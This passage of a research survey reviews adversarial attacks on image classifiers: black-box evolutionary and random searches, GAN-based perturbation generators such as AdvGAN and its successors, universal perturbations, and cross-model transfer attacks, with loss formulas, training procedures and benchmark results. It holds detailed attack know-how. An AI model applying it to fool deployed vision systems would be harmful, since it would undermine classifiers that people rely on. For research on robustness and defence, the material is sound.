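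Easy tasks also hide differences between attacks. In an untargeted test on Inception-v3, Square Attack fooled the network on about 35% of pictures with its first query, before it had received any feedback, so search did not contribute to those successes. Suya and colleagues recommend testing with targeted attacks, small budgets and adversarially trained networks, where the gaps between attacks are wider.

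Suya and colleagues also tested targeted attacks on a model that returns only its top label and that label's score, the setting for which Ilyas and colleagues had adapted NES. An adapted Square Attack beat NES by a wide margin as the number of queries grew, up to 100,000. However, Suya and colleagues had designed a new schedule for shrinking the perturbation because the fixed threshold from NES did not work for Square Attack, so part of the gap may come from tuning. SignFlip, a random search that uses only the label, mostly did better than the adapted Square Attack, so using more information doesn't always make an attack stronger.

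### Does one picture have many separate solutions?

The usual argument for a population is that a search holding one image can get stuck at a local optimum, a perturbation that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Zarzecki and Arabas tested whether adversarial attacks have many such optima by writing a deliberately local search. It raises one randomly chosen value at a time and keeps the change if the objective, the classifier's loss minus a penalty on the perturbation's squared L2 size, does not get worse. Once the label changes, the search shrinks each altered value in turn as far as it can while the label stays wrong.

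Zarzecki and Arabas ran this search on each picture with many random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. They report 1,000 seeds in one place and 100 in another. For many pictures, different seeds led the search to alter different pixels and produce perturbations of different size and quality. They take this as evidence of many local optima.

The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because their search can stop in different places even when there is only one optimum. For example, a classifier might err whenever two changes $a$ and $b$ add up to 1 or more. The smallest change that fools it is (0.5, 0.5), and there are no other local optima. With steps of 0.3, one run might grow to (0.9, 0.3), and shrinking $a$ and then $b$ as far as possible leaves (0.7, 0.3). Another might grow to (0.6, 0.6) and finish at (0.4, 0.6). Lowering the larger value slightly and raising the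 smaller one by the same amount would improve either result, so neither run stopped at a local optimum.

The experiment does show that many different changes to a picture can fool a classifier. Whether those changes lie on separate peaks matters less than whether some are much better than others. Mądry and colleagues' repeated PGD runs ended with nearly the same loss, which suggests that an attacker with a fixed L-infinity budget gains little by searching for the best optimum. Kim and colleagues' curves also suggest that many working perturbations are connected. The case for a global search is stronger when the attacker wants the smallest possible change, because in that setting the results varied with the random seed.

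### Seven optimisers with 500 candidates each

Zarzecki and Arabas then compared seven population methods, each with 500 candidates and up to 500 rounds. Four were versions of differential evolution, of which one was the plain version and three (JADE, SADE and SHADE) adapt their own settings. The other three were a genetic algorithm; Grey Wolf Optimizer, which moves candidates towards the current leaders; and INFO, which moves them using weighted averages. The attacks were score-based, and any wrong label counted as a success.

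At an L-infinity budget of 0.01, no method fooled the CIFAR-10 network on more than about 5% of pictures, and none fooled the ImageNet network at all. The table gives success rates at the larger budgets with a penalty weight of 0.1. Its last column gives the root-mean-square change per value in the successful CIFAR-10 attacks at a budget of 0.1.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 0.2 | ImageNet, 0.1 | ImageNet, 0.2 | Size |
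|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61.0% | 97.4% | 90% | 100% | 0.057 |
| Differential evolution | 59.7% | 74.0% | 80% | 100% | 0.074 |
| JADE | 50.6% | 81.8% | 80% | 100% | 0.063 |
| SADE | 37.7% | 66.2% | 80% | 100% | 0.063 |
| SHADE | 40.3% | 89.6% | 80% | 95% | 0.061 |
| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 32.5% | 62.3% | 90% | 100% | 0.089 |
| INFO | 26.0% | 53.3% | 50% | 85% | 0.056 |

These are large budgets. A change of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the experiment skipped the range between 0.01 and 0.1, which most other work uses. The samples were also small. The percentages appear to come from 77 CIFAR-10 pictures and 20 ImageNet pictures, so the genetic algorithm's lead over differential evolution in the first column is a single picture. The experiment attacked only one network per dataset, a network similar to VGG for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet,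 and both designs are about a decade old. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks on newer architectures such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 usually required more queries per success than attacks on ResNet-50 or VGG-19.

Adaptation reduced the size of the changes more reliably than it raised the success rate. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, plain differential evolution fooled the network more often than any of its adaptive versions, but with larger perturbations. The ranking also depends on the penalty weight. The genetic algorithm's success rate in the first column rises from 61.0% to 81.8% with a weight of 1 and falls to 33.8% with a weight of 100. At a weight of 100, Grey Wolf Optimizer leads with 64.9%.

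Zarzecki and Arabas did not include Square Attack, SimBA or plain random sampling in their comparison, but their results suggest that random sampling would have been a serious competitor. If every value of a perturbation is random and uniform between −ε and ε, its root-mean-square size is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.058 at a budget of 0.1. The genetic algorithm's successful perturbations had a size of 0.057. With no penalty on size, every success on CIFAR-10 came in the first of up to 500 rounds, when the candidates were still close to random noise. This is strange for a search that aimed only to raise the loss, and it may point to a fault in the set-up.

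Zarzecki and Arabas report that, with the penalty, the genetic algorithm's successful attacks at a budget of 0.1 took an average of 11.2 queries. That number probably counts rounds, which would make it about 5,600 queries if each round uses 500. GenAttack, with a population of six, needed a median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10 for the harder task of reaching a chosen label at half the budget. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a population of 500 with default settings looks inefficient.

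### Queries, running time and size

An attack can use few queries but run slowly, and one that uses few queries and runs quickly may have to change the image enough for a person to notice.

Suya and colleagues show that which attack is better can depend on whether queries or running time are measured. They compared RayS with an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the answers so far to choose the next query. Both use only the labels the target model returns. Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often at small numbers of queries, but RayS did far better for the same running time because fitting the statistical model is slow. When the attacks had access to all the scores, Square Attack beat Bayesian optimisation on both queries and time.

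The running times of DACES showed that a population can save time even when it saves no queries. An attacker with many pictures can get much of the same time saving by running a simple search on all of them at once.

The size of the change to the image is the easiest measure to overlook, because an attack with a fixed limit gains nothing by staying below it. After Square Attack succeeds at 0.03, the attacker would have to run it again at a lower limit, using more queries, to learn whether 0.01 would have been enough. Suya and colleagues conclude from the literature that random search and other gradient-free attacks tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially an L-infinity one, while attacks that estimate gradients tend to do better at finding the smallest change.

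### When a population is worth its cost

For an attacker who sees scores and has a fixed L-infinity budget, the sensible default is to try images made on a surrogate model first, if one is available, and then use Square Attack. Neither BlackboxBench nor Zarzecki and Arabas compared Square Attack with a well-tuned genetic algorithm, which might do better, but neither set of results suggests a large gain.

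The case for evolutionary search is stronger when the model returns only labels and the attacker wants the smallest L2 change. DACES and CGBA did best on different networks, so running both is safer than relying on either alone.

Differential evolution also remains a good choice for a one-pixel attack. SimBA and Square Attack build a perturbation from many small changes, but a one-pixel attack can change only one pixel. Differential evolution can keep several promising positions in its population while it adjusts their colours.

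Evolutionary search can also help a developer who wants to map a classifier's weak points. MAP-Elites and multi-objective search return a set of adversarial images from one run. SimBA and Square Attack return one image per run, so the developer would have to rerun them for every class or budget.

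## How does a GAN learn to produce perturbations?

An attacker trains a network to alter photographs in ways that mislead a particular classifier. The trained network then attacks each new photograph in a single forward pass, so most of the computation happens during training.

### A network that attacks in one pass

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained such networks without a GAN. They froze the weights of the target classifier $f$ and trained a network $g$ to minimise, over many images $x$,

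$$\beta\, L_2\big(g(x),\, x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\, r(f(x), t)\big)$$

where $L_2$ measures the distance between two lists of numbers. The first term keeps the altered picture close to the original, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. The second pulls the classifier's probabilities towards a list $r$ in which the target label $t$ comes first. To make this list, Baluja and Fischer copied the classifier's own probabilities, set the target's entry to 1.5 times the largest one, and rescaled everything to add up to one.

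Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants "7". The entry for "7" becomes 1.20, and rescaling gives 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". The network therefore only has to raise the probability of "7" above that of "3", which should take a smaller change to the image than making the classifier certain of "7".

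Each network learns to target one label, so MNIST needed ten networks. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the simplest design's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% of digits, but made the digits harder to recognise. Hayes and Danezis trained an attacking network at about the same time. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that their network cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 6.8%.

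Baluja and Fischer trained networks to attack Inception-ResNet-v2, an ImageNet classifier. Those that redrew the whole picture made the classifier output the target label on 56.6% to 92.1% of images. Those that produced only a perturbation to add to the photograph succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% of images when the target was binoculars, a soccer ball or a zebra, but on almost none when it was a volcano, although Baluja and Fischer had tuned their settings on that class. The attacking networks took hours to train, compared with weeks for the classifier.

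### The three losses of AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator and called the result AdvGAN. The generator $G$ takes a photograph $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The altered picture $x + G(x)$ goes to the discriminator $D$ and to the target classifier $f$. The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{hinge}$$

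The first term measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label. In the experiments it is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, or zero once the target leads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f(x+G(x))_i - f(x+G(x))_t,\; 0\right)$$

The second term is the ordinary GAN game, with the altered picture in place of a generated one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big)$$

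The discriminator judges each picture on its own and never compares the altered picture with its original. A generator that replaced a cat with a different, equally lifelike cat would satisfy it. The third term therefore ties the picture to the original by charging for any perturbation whose L2 size exceeds a limit $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The table shows these terms for one photograph of a cat that the attacker wants labelled "dog". The numbers are invented, with $c = 1.5$ and both weights set to 1. The table omits the first half of the GAN term because the generator cannot change it.

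| Perturbation | Cat score | Dog score | $D$ | L2 size | $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ | $\log(1-D)$ | $\mathcal{L}_{hinge}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.0 | −0.69 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Faint | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Moderate | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Large | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0 | −0.05 | 2.5 | 2.45 |

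The unaltered photograph looks the most real but has the highest total loss, because the classifier still labels it a cat. The moderate perturbation has the lowest total loss even though it exceeds the size limit, because the hinge term penalises large perturbations without forbidding them. Xiao and colleagues report their results under strict L-infinity limits, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so they presumably clipped the generator's output as well.

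### One training step

A step of training, in the usual order for a GAN, goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of photographs. Xiao and colleagues used 128 at a time.
2. Run the generator on each photograph and add the perturbation it returns.
3. Show the discriminator the real and the altered pictures, and adjust its weights so that it separates them better.
4. Pass the altered pictures through the updated discriminator and through the classifier, and compute the three losses.
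5. Backpropagate the total through both networks to the pixels of the altered pictures, and from there into the generator. Adjust only the generator's weights.
6. Repeat with the next batch.

In practice, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, a common change that makes GAN training more stable.

Step 5 needs the classifier's gradients, so the attack is white-box during training. Afterwards the attacker needs only the generator, which is why Xiao and colleagues call the setting "semi-whitebox". They report that the trained generator altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, while FGSM took 0.06 seconds and an attack that optimised each image separately took more than three hours.

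These times don't include training. An attacker who trains for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 needs 3 million gradient calculations on the classifier, the same number that ten-step PGD needs for 300,000 images. Updating the generator and discriminator takes further computation. The generator described above also doesn't take a target label as input, so the attacker must train a separate one for each target label.

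### Copying a target that reveals only its outputs

When the target's weights are secret, the attacker can train a surrogate model to copy the target, then attack the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues did this by distillation. They gave the target $b$ images that were not in its training set, recorded the probabilities it returned, and trained the surrogate $f$ to return the same ones.

This worked poorly when they trained the copy once and then left it alone. The copy agrees with the target on ordinary photographs, but nothing makes it agree on the strange pictures that a generator produces. The generator then learns to exploit mistakes that only the copy makes. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternated between two updates:

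1. Hold the copy fixed, and train the generator and discriminator against it with the three losses.
2. Hold the generator fixed, submit its newest adversarial images to the target, and train the copy to match the target's answers on those images as well as on the ordinary ones.

The second update corrects the errors in the copy that the generator has been exploiting. The table shows success rates for targeted attacks on three MNIST networks, A to C, and two CIFAR-10 networks.

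| Network that the generator trains against | A | B | C | ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| A copy, updated throughout | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| A copy, trained once | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

The fixed copy did best against network C, which had the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 the fixed copy was nearly useless, but the updated copy achieved most of the white-box success rate.

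This black-box attack still seems to depend on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues claim otherwise, because the generator learns from a surrogate and the attacker hopes that the generated images will also fool the target. The updates keep the surrogate close to the target, but they require queries, and Xiao and colleagues do not report how many. With 10,000 images and ten rounds of updates, for example, the attacker would make 10,000 queries for the ordinary images and 100,000 for the adversarial ones. After that, the attacker needs no queries to perturb new photographs. The target must also return probabilities, as in a score-based attack.

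### Against defended models, and what 92.76% means

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on networks defended by three kinds of adversarial training: training on FGSM images, ensemble adversarial training, and training on PGD images, as Mądry and colleagues did. They made the adversarial images using an undefended network with the same architecture as the defended one, so the attack did not take the defence into account.

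AdvGAN had a higher success rate than FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and defence. The exception was MNIST network B with PGD training, where FGSM succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%. All the rates were low, with AdvGAN's ranging from 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and from 13.94% to 29.47% on CIFAR-10. Some of the CIFAR-10 successes may be ordinary mistakes, since even the network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered pictures.

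In the black-box version of this test, AdvGAN trained on a copy distilled from the target's outputs, while the other two attacks transferred their images from a different network and did not query the target. Despite this extra information, AdvGAN led FGSM by only 24.28% to 22.96% against PGD training on CIFAR-10.

The abstract of the AdvGAN paper also reports first place "with 92.76% accuracy" in a public MNIST contest. This is the share of AdvGAN's images that the defended network still labelled correctly, not the share that fooled it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who set out the rules in *mnist challenge*, asked for altered digits on which the network would have low accuracy, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The network got the other 7.24% wrong, or 724 of the 10,000 test digits, including any it would have missed without an attack.

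AdvGAN won the black-box part of the contest. The runner-up ran PGD on three adversarially trained copies of the network and reduced the network's accuracy to 93.54%, and AdvGAN caused 78 more errors than that. Madry and colleagues kept the network's weights secret and had entrants email a file of altered digits. Entrants could not query the network freely, so AdvGAN's result probably came more from transfer than from continually updating a copy of the network.

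In a white-box test on a public version of the network, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD. Results on the contest's white-box leaderboard, which uses the once-secret network, suggest that PGD with restarts would have closed much of that gap. There, 100 steps of PGD left 92.52% accuracy, and repeating the attack from 50 random starts lowered that to 89.62%. The best entry, from 2021, reached 88.00%. The two networks have different weights, so these results don't show where AdvGAN would rank on the leaderboard.

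### What later versions changed

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) gave the generator a compact summary of the features the target classifier finds in each photograph, instead of the photograph itself. This summary is the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer. The generator turns it and some random noise into a complete adversarial image. They argue that small changes disturb these features more easily than they disturb the pixels.

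On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, AdvGAN++ succeeded on 97.2% of images for ResNet-32 and 99.92% for the Wide ResNet, compared with AdvGAN's 94.7% and 99.3%. The gains were larger on defended networks. On a ResNet-32 trained on FGSM images, the rate was 29.36%, compared with 16.03% for AdvGAN. Mangla and colleagues had an easier goal with AdvGAN++ because they accepted any wrong label, whereas Xiao and colleagues concentrated on chosen labels with AdvGAN. Mangla and colleagues also do not report how much they changed the images. Their comparison swaps AdvGAN's published rates for ensemble training with those for PGD training, so some gains look too large and others too small. For the Wide ResNet with PGD training, they list 43.2% against 13.94%, but AdvGAN's published rate was 20.75%. With the correct rates, AdvGAN++ still does better in every comparison.

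It is unclear how much the classifier's features contributed to this lead. Baluja and Fischer had already tried giving their networks one of the classifier's inner layers alongside the image, and success rates barely changed. With $\beta$ at 0.001, for instance, the simplest design scored 95.4% with the extra input and 95.9% without it. AdvGAN++ is also less convenient than AdvGAN, because the attacker must run each new photograph through the target's layers before the generator can start.

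Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, describe AI-GAN as similar to AdvGAN, except that its generator also receives the label the attacker wants. One generator can then learn to target all ten CIFAR-10 labels, whereas the version above needs ten generators.

PAR-AdvGAN alters the picture in several steps instead of one. Simply running AdvGAN's generator on its own output makes the perturbation grow quickly, because the generator treats the altered picture as a fresh photograph. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, therefore gave the generator the original $x_0$ at every step, along with the latest version:

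$$P_t = G(x^{t-1}, x_0), \qquad x^{t} = \mathrm{clip}(x^{t-1} + P_t)$$

They also replaced the hinge with two penalties, $\|P_t\|_2$ on the size of each step and $\|x^t - x_0\|_2$ on the total distance from the original. If an image has two values and the generator changes them by (3, 0) and then by (−2, 1), the steps have sizes of 3 and 2.24, but the total change is (1, 1), with a size of 1.41. The first penalty discourages large jumps, and the second lets the generator lower its loss by undoing an earlier change.

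Zhang and colleagues tested the images on networks that the generator had not trained against, with perturbations of roughly matched size. For generators trained on Inception-v3, their method had an average success rate of 55.58% at the smallest size, compared with 31.04% for AdvGAN, and 72.84% at the largest, compared with 63.80%. But for generators trained on Inception-ResNet-v2, AdvGAN did better at the largest size, with 73.72% compared with 57.21%.

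Despite its extra steps, PAR-AdvGAN altered 335.5 images per second when the source network was Inception-v3, compared with 176.5 for FGSM and 5.5 for PGD. With Inception-ResNet-v2, a larger network, FGSM fell to 76.1 images per second. PAR-AdvGAN stayed at 332.8 because a trained generator does not run the classifier.

### What does the discriminator add?

AdvGAN uses a discriminator to keep its images realistic, even though its experiments already limit how much any pixel value can change. A norm limit treats all perturbations of the same size alike, but a speckle is more noticeable on a clear sky than on gravel. A discriminator could in principle learn to penalise the speckle on the sky and allow it on gravel.

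Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the loss in tests on MNIST, keeping the perturbation limit of 0.3. The attack's success rate was 98.3% with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. A loss like Baluja and Fischer's, with a plain penalty on the perturbation's size, gave 86.2%. The discriminator's benefit is odd, since requiring realism adds a constraint on the attack. It may have helped by making training more stable, but the experiment doesn't isolate a cause.

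Merrigan and Smeaton ran a similar test on face recognition. They adapted AdvGAN++ to make a recogniser identify altered photographs as one particular actor, and trained the generator with and without a discriminator under the same limit on pixel changes.

| | With discriminator | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the recogniser used in training | 98% | 98% |
| Success on a different recogniser | 99% | 97% |
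| Success on the first recogniser after blurring | 87% | 59% |
| Training time per epoch | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

Merrigan and Smeaton conclude that the discriminator was not training the generator to hide its changes, because it gave every picture, altered or not, a probability of about 0.5. But a discriminator also ends at 0.5 when the generator hides its changes so well that altered pictures can't be told from unaltered ones, so this output can't show whether the discriminator helped. Their blurring result suggests that it had some effect. Without the discriminator, the generator may have relied more on fine noise, which blurring removes. Each column comes from a single training run, however, and they found GAN training unstable, so another run could give a different gap.

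For very small changes, the norm limit alone probably keeps the altered picture realistic. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of ImageNet pictures, one original and one altered by at most 0.01 per value. The workers chose the altered picture as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But 0.01 is less than three steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and the study included no pictures made without a discriminator, so it can't show that the discriminator made the altered pictures realistic. At larger limits, such as 0.3 on MNIST, the changes are visible, so a discriminator has more to detect.

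### One perturbation for every photograph

An attacker can also train a generator to produce a single perturbation that works on most photographs, known as a universal perturbation. Instead of a photograph, the generator receives the same fixed pattern of random numbers $z$ every time, and training minimises the first loss averaged over many photographs:

$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(x + G(z)\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

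Because $z$ never changes, the trained generator always produces the same perturbation. The attacker can store it, discard the generator and add the perturbation to any new photograph.

A linear classifier shows how one perturbation can fool a classifier on different images. Suppose the true class leads its rival by $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the image and $w$ holds one weight per pixel value. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the image. If 3,072 weights have an average size of 0.05 and the attacker moves each pixel value by 8/255 in the worst direction, the lead falls by about 4.8 for every image (ignoring the clipping of pixel values), so the perturbation fools the classifier on every image whose lead is smaller than that. A deep network responds differently to different images, so a universal perturbation works only as far as those responses have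 something in common.

Baluja and Fischer found this effect by accident. The networks they had trained to output perturbations returned nearly the same pattern for every photograph. One network, trained to make the classifier answer "soccer ball", drew part of a ghostly ball in the lower left corner of every picture, and 78.8% of the images got that label. A person would notice these perturbations, which were large changes confined to the edges and corners of the picture. The result shows that one visible pattern can fool a classifier on most photographs, but it doesn't show that an invisible one can.

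## Do generated perturbations fool models the attacker never saw?

AdvGAN's black-box version must query the target for its output probabilities to keep its copy of the target accurate. If a generator's perturbations also fooled classifiers it wasn't trained against, the attacker could train it against any public network and avoid those queries.

### Why a perturbation carries over

Classifiers that learned the same task from similar pictures tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, so a change that pushes a photograph across one model's boundary often pushes it across another's. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) reviews earlier work on this, including Tramèr and colleagues' finding that transferable adversarial examples can fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions, and that two models' regions are more likely to overlap when they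 have more dimensions. Demontis and colleagues linked transfer to the size of the target model's gradients, how well they line up with those of the surrogate model used to craft the attack, and how much the surrogate's loss varies.

A perturbation fails to transfer when it exploits a quirk of the surrogate, the model used to build it. The ten-step iterated FGSM attack that Wang and colleagues built on ResNet-50 almost always fooled that network, but it fooled Inception-v3 on only 17.7% of images and the vision transformer ViT on 7.5%.

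Training one perturbation on many images may make it depend less on quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the target's loss at a rate of 1 on each of three photographs. The surrogate has the same average rate, but its rates on the individual photographs are −2, 3 and 2. An attack that optimises each photograph separately lowers the value on the first, which raises the surrogate's loss but reduces the target's. A single change for all three follows the average, so it raises the value and increases the target's loss on every photograph.

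A generator can make a different perturbation for each image, but it has to learn from thousands of images with a limited number of weights, so it has difficulty exploiting quirks that the surrogate shows only on individual images. It can still learn to exploit any quirk that the surrogate shows on every image.

### Training on paintings to attack photographs

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on pictures unlike those the target classifies. They used about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, and then attacked ImageNet photographs. The method, known as CDTP, trains the generator as follows:

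1. Run the generator on a batch of paintings. It outputs complete pictures, with no limit on the changes.
2. Clip every value to within the budget of the original painting.
3. Pass the original and the altered paintings through a classifier whose weights stay fixed.
4. Compute the loss and adjust the generator to raise it.

Naseer and colleagues call the classifier a discriminator, but it stays fixed while the generator trains, so the two networks are not trained against each other as in a GAN. The paintings need no labels, because the classifier's prediction for the unperturbed painting can serve as the true class $y$.

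Their main change is the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy looks only at the altered picture. The relativistic loss compares its scores $a'$ with the original's scores $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rel} = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

Suppose the original scores 8 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "car", and the altered picture scores 6, 4 and 1. The classifier still gives "cat" a probability of 0.88, so ordinary cross-entropy is 0.13, and its gradient with respect to the cat score has a size of 0.12. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the scores, which are −2, 1 and 0. It comes to 3.35, and its gradient has a size of 0.96, about eight times as large. The generator therefore gets a strong signal even while the classifier remains confident.

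Naseer and colleagues also argue that the comparison gives a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports this explanation only as a belief among researchers, but the gain itself is clear. With a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152 and a perturbation budget of 10/255, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes) from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

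Naseer and colleagues then compared CDTP with attacks that optimise each image separately. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images at 16/255, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. It includes TI-DIM, the strongest per-image attack they tested. For the last column, they blurred the generator's output slightly before clipping.

| Target | TI-DIM | CDTP, paintings | CDTP, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
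| Inception-v4 | 75.2% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 69.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 59.2% | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Three networks with ensemble adversarial training, average | 43.8% | 69.6% | 81.7% |

The reported average "absolute" gains of 46.6% on ordinary networks and 86.5% on defended ones are relative increases. In percentage points, the gains are 31.6 and 37.9, which are still large.

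The results are weaker when the fixed classifier also comes from another field. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on chest X-rays against ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia. At a budget of 10/255, the generator changed 22.0% of ResNet-50's labels, compared with 18.1% for random noise. In their conclusion, they cite a success rate of about 88% for this generator, but that was on VGG-19 at 32/255, where noise changed 61.1% of the labels.

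### Disturbing the middle of the network

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, removed the class scores from the loss altogether. Their method, LTP, also trains a generator against a fixed classifier, but rewards it for changing the output of one middle layer $l$ as much as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{feat} = \left\| f_l(x) - f_l(\hat{x}) \right\|_F^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ is the altered image after clipping, and the formula sums the squared differences over all the layer's outputs.

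The first layers of a convolutional network detect colours and edges, and disturbing them takes a larger perturbation. The last layers detect whole objects and differ more between networks. The middle layers respond to textures, which many networks detect in similar ways. Nakka and Salzmann measured the similarity of the middle layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, and typically found values above 0.75. Cox and Bunzel cite a range of 0.32 to 0.57 for most pairs of convolutional networks, though the two measurements may not be comparable.

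The table gives fooling rates at 10/255 on networks other than the surrogate, averaged over five surrogates. The published averages for the last three rows include attacks on the surrogate, so the table shows averages recalculated without those attacks.

| Training pictures | CDTP | LTP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| Paintings | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 37.2% | 56.7% |

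Training on comics worked about as well as training on ImageNet photographs, so the attacker hardly needs data like the target's. The choice of surrogate mattered more. LTP generators trained on ImageNet averaged 94.9% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and 71.6% with VGG-16.

LTP also worked on object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. At 16/255, generators trained on comics cut the average score of four detectors from 62.7 to 10.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, while CDTP cut it to 21.1. Nakka and Salzmann chose the layer by trying about five per network. They report that the best layer did not depend on the target, so an attacker could choose it in advance.

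### The February 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested both methods and five other generation-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The surrogate was ResNet-50 unless they specified otherwise. The targets were eight ordinary networks (four convolutional networks and four transformers) and five defences. The published average covers all 13, including ResNet-50 itself. The second and fourth columns below are averages calculated from the individual scores.

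| Attack | Seven ordinary models besides ResNet-50 | ViT | Five defences | Adversarially trained model | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 87.5% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 41.1% | 75.07% |
| CDTP | 76.7% | 38.3% | 54.3% | 42.1% | 69.64% |
| DSVA | 68.9% | 56.3% | 42.1% | 42.5% | 58.52% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 50.7% | 18.1% | 51.2% | 41.2% | 52.24% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 30.7% | 43.6% | 45.7% | 48.19% |
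| ADA | 53.5% | 18.1% | 25.2% | 38.4% | 44.05% |
| FAP | 40.8% | 16.0% | 36.8% | 41.8% | 42.85% |
| *Not generation-based* | | | | | |
| I-FGSM | 19.6% | 7.5% | 24.6% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| PGN | 75.7% | 50.1% | 57.8% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 68.4% | 60.3% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 90.6% | 82.0% | 60.9% | 91.2% |
| DRA | 88.2% | 75.3% | 82.3% | 70.8% | 86.4% |

LTP fooled the four convolutional networks on 98.4% to 99.8% of images. Its success rate on transformers ranged from 53.5% on ViT to 98.4% on Visformer, which includes convolutions. DSVA was the only generation-based attack to beat LTP on ViT. It trains its generator to disturb the features of two transformers trained on unlabelled images, so a surrogate of the same type as the target probably helps.

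PGN and MEF, the two strongest gradient-based attacks, look for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. Such perturbations should depend less on the exact surrogate. MEF and LTP performed almost equally well on the ordinary models, but MEF did better on ViT and against the defences. Like any trained generator, LTP needs much less computation per photograph.

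OPS did far better than either by computing gradients over many transformed copies of the image and randomly altered versions of the surrogate. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks across categories because attackers can combine attacks from different categories. They also note that many recent attacks gain transferability by using more computation, which the success rates do not reflect.

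Generators transfer much less well when the attacker wants a particular label. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) adapts the CDTP approach by training a generator to make the classifier's output for altered pictures resemble its output for real examples of the target class, using 1,300 examples per class. This generator averaged 29.9% in the benchmark. The best targeted generator, M3D, averaged 46.8%. It learns from two classifiers at once and is trained to reduce their disagreement, so that it relies less on the quirks of either.

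### What the adversarially trained column measures

The generation-based attacks scored between 38.4% and 45.7% against the adversarially trained model. These scores may overstate the attacks' success because the benchmark counts every wrong label, including mistakes the model would have made without an attack, and does not give the model's error rate on unaltered images.

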